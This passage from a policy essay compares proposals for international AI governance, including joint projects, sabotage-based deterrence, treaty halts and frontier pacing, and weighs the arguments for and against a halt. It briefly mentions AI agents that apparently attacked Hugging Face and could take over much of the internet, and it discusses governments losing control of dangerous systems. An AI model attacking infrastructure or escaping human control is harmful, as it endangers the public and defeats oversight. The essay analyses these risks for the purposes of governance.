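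*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes further and proposes a joint international project that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other attempts. With no competitors, the project could spend as long as it liked on safety. Finke warns that it could become more powerful than any of its member states, and that a state whose participation was essential could hold up the whole plan.

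*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's chief AI officer), proposes deterrence instead of a treaty. They expect a government to sabotage a rival that seems about to dominate the world through AI, by hacking if possible and by bombing if necessary. If every leading state knows this, none should try to dominate in this way. Governments would have to judge from secret intelligence when a rival had gone too far. The MIRI draft relies on the same threat but adds rules on evidence, targets and when to stop. Without such rules, a government might attack because of a false alarm, and its victim might not believe that the attack was only about AI.

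### Slowing down without stopping

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its main request, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is for the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signatories wanted governments to have the option, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

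A day later, the letter had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI itself endorsed the letter's aim. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause its own model training, and that Altman afterwards said society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities. IFP recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

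In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei considered this urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

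*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. State lawmakers who had led the passage of frontier AI laws had already written in a letter that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the legislation would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and is delaying part of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

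Requiring developers to wait a fixed time before using a new model to help build its successor would restrict fast self-improvement more than slow self-improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six rounds of improvement a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. The rule would have little effect if each generation already took many months to develop. If automated research cut that time to two weeks, a 60- to 90-day wait would make progress several times slower. But the rule would not limit how much a model improved in each round, and developers could still use older models during the wait.

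Amodei's plan is weakest on China. The September essay says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice America's lead, and the November one supports keeping export controls on chips. Anthropic has also argued that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. A longer lead would give American companies more time for safety work, but Beijing has little reason to join an arrangement meant to keep it behind. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination.

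An Anthropic report discussed by Fudan University describes a full pause that would apply only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could verify that the others had stopped. Fudan's commentary concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part.

### What each design would need

The table compares the proposals on membership, verification and exit. Several do not specify exit terms, so some entries in the last column describe the likely consequences of leaving.

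| Design | Who must join first | What others must verify | If a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | United States and China | Where chips are, what they do, and what researchers work on | It gives up its large groups of chips within a year and may still face attack |
| Finke's five-year cap | NATO members and China, in Finke's example | The size of training runs | It is free after four months, and others may follow |
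| Atomic-agency equivalent | United States and China | Safety at declared projects, and the absence of secret ones | Inspections stop, and other states must decide on penalties |
| Certified regulators | Large markets and chip suppliers | Each country's laws and how well it enforces them | It loses its certificate, and with it trade and chips |
| Red lines | United States and China, then others with capable models | What models can do and how they behave | The ban no longer binds it, and rivals may cross the same lines |
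| Joint project | Every state with a leading developer | That nobody runs a rival project | Its scientists take their knowledge home |
| Threat of sabotage | Nobody, but at least two rivals must be able to attack | Rivals' progress, through spying | There is nothing to leave; the threat fails once a state can protect its project |
| Amodei's pacing plan | United States and other democracies, then China | Companies' training and safety practices | Rivals would probably speed up again |

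A state leaving is most dangerous under the joint project, because it might take copies of the world's best model. Certification handles departures best, because a state that leaves loses trade without any new decision or use of force. But that penalty does not stop a country that can do without the trade.

### The case against a halt, and the replies

Opponents of a halt argue that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to about 60 million preventable deaths. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and that their draft protects specialised medical research. That may not be enough, because the draft would halt development of general-purpose models, which have produced many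 of AI's recent advances in mathematics.

Supporters of a halt think the risk outweighs even losses on that scale. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, more than the ten-year halt would lose. A 30-year halt would have to cut the chance by more than two points to save more lives than it lost. The calculation holds only if a halt would reduce the danger and not just postpone it.

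Whether a pause would reduce the risk depends on what researchers could learn during it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to understand dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. Some opponents of a halt go further and say that researchers will learn even more from the next models, which may solve alignment themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that a system capable of solving alignment may already be too dangerous to trust. They also warn that once a catastrophic model exists, governments will have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is much more intrusive.

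A halt would also concentrate power. Under the MIRI draft, two governments could decide which research was legal, monitor scientists and change the treaty without a vote by the other members. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, one company might build a superintelligence that answered to between one and ten people. If anyone could control such a system, that would be worse than the power the draft gives the two governments, but it does not justify the draft's lack of checks on them. Other countries could reasonably demand a vote on amendments and an independent court before joining.

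Cheating could be more rewarding during a halt than in a race, since a secret project would only have to surpass AI systems that were no longer advancing. The cheating government would have fewer chips and researchers, and it might lose control of whatever it built. The danger of losing control should deter governments that believe in it, but those that don't are the most likely to cheat. A halt therefore needs strong verification even if most members support it sincerely.

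Some critics suspect that the leading companies want limits that suit them. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can punish banks, according to Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

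Amodei partly answers this suspicion in his November proposal by calling for legislation, including government power to block risky training. The suspicion is still a good reason to let governments set the limits and to publish any agreement between companies. It is a weaker argument against the limits themselves, because they would restrict the leading developers' next models more than anyone else's.

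Other critics consider pacing too weak. Responding to Amodei's June essay, Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI argued that a plan has to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its release. The waiting period in the November proposal applies to development, but only American law would enforce it.

The use of force is the hardest part of a halt to defend. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, defeating the agreement's purpose of keeping people alive. They reply that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that clear rules would make such attacks rarer and more limited. This is plausible for weaker states, but an agreement between nuclear powers would be safer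 if each side could stop the other's training runs without bombing, for example with the shutdown switches that the draft leaves out.
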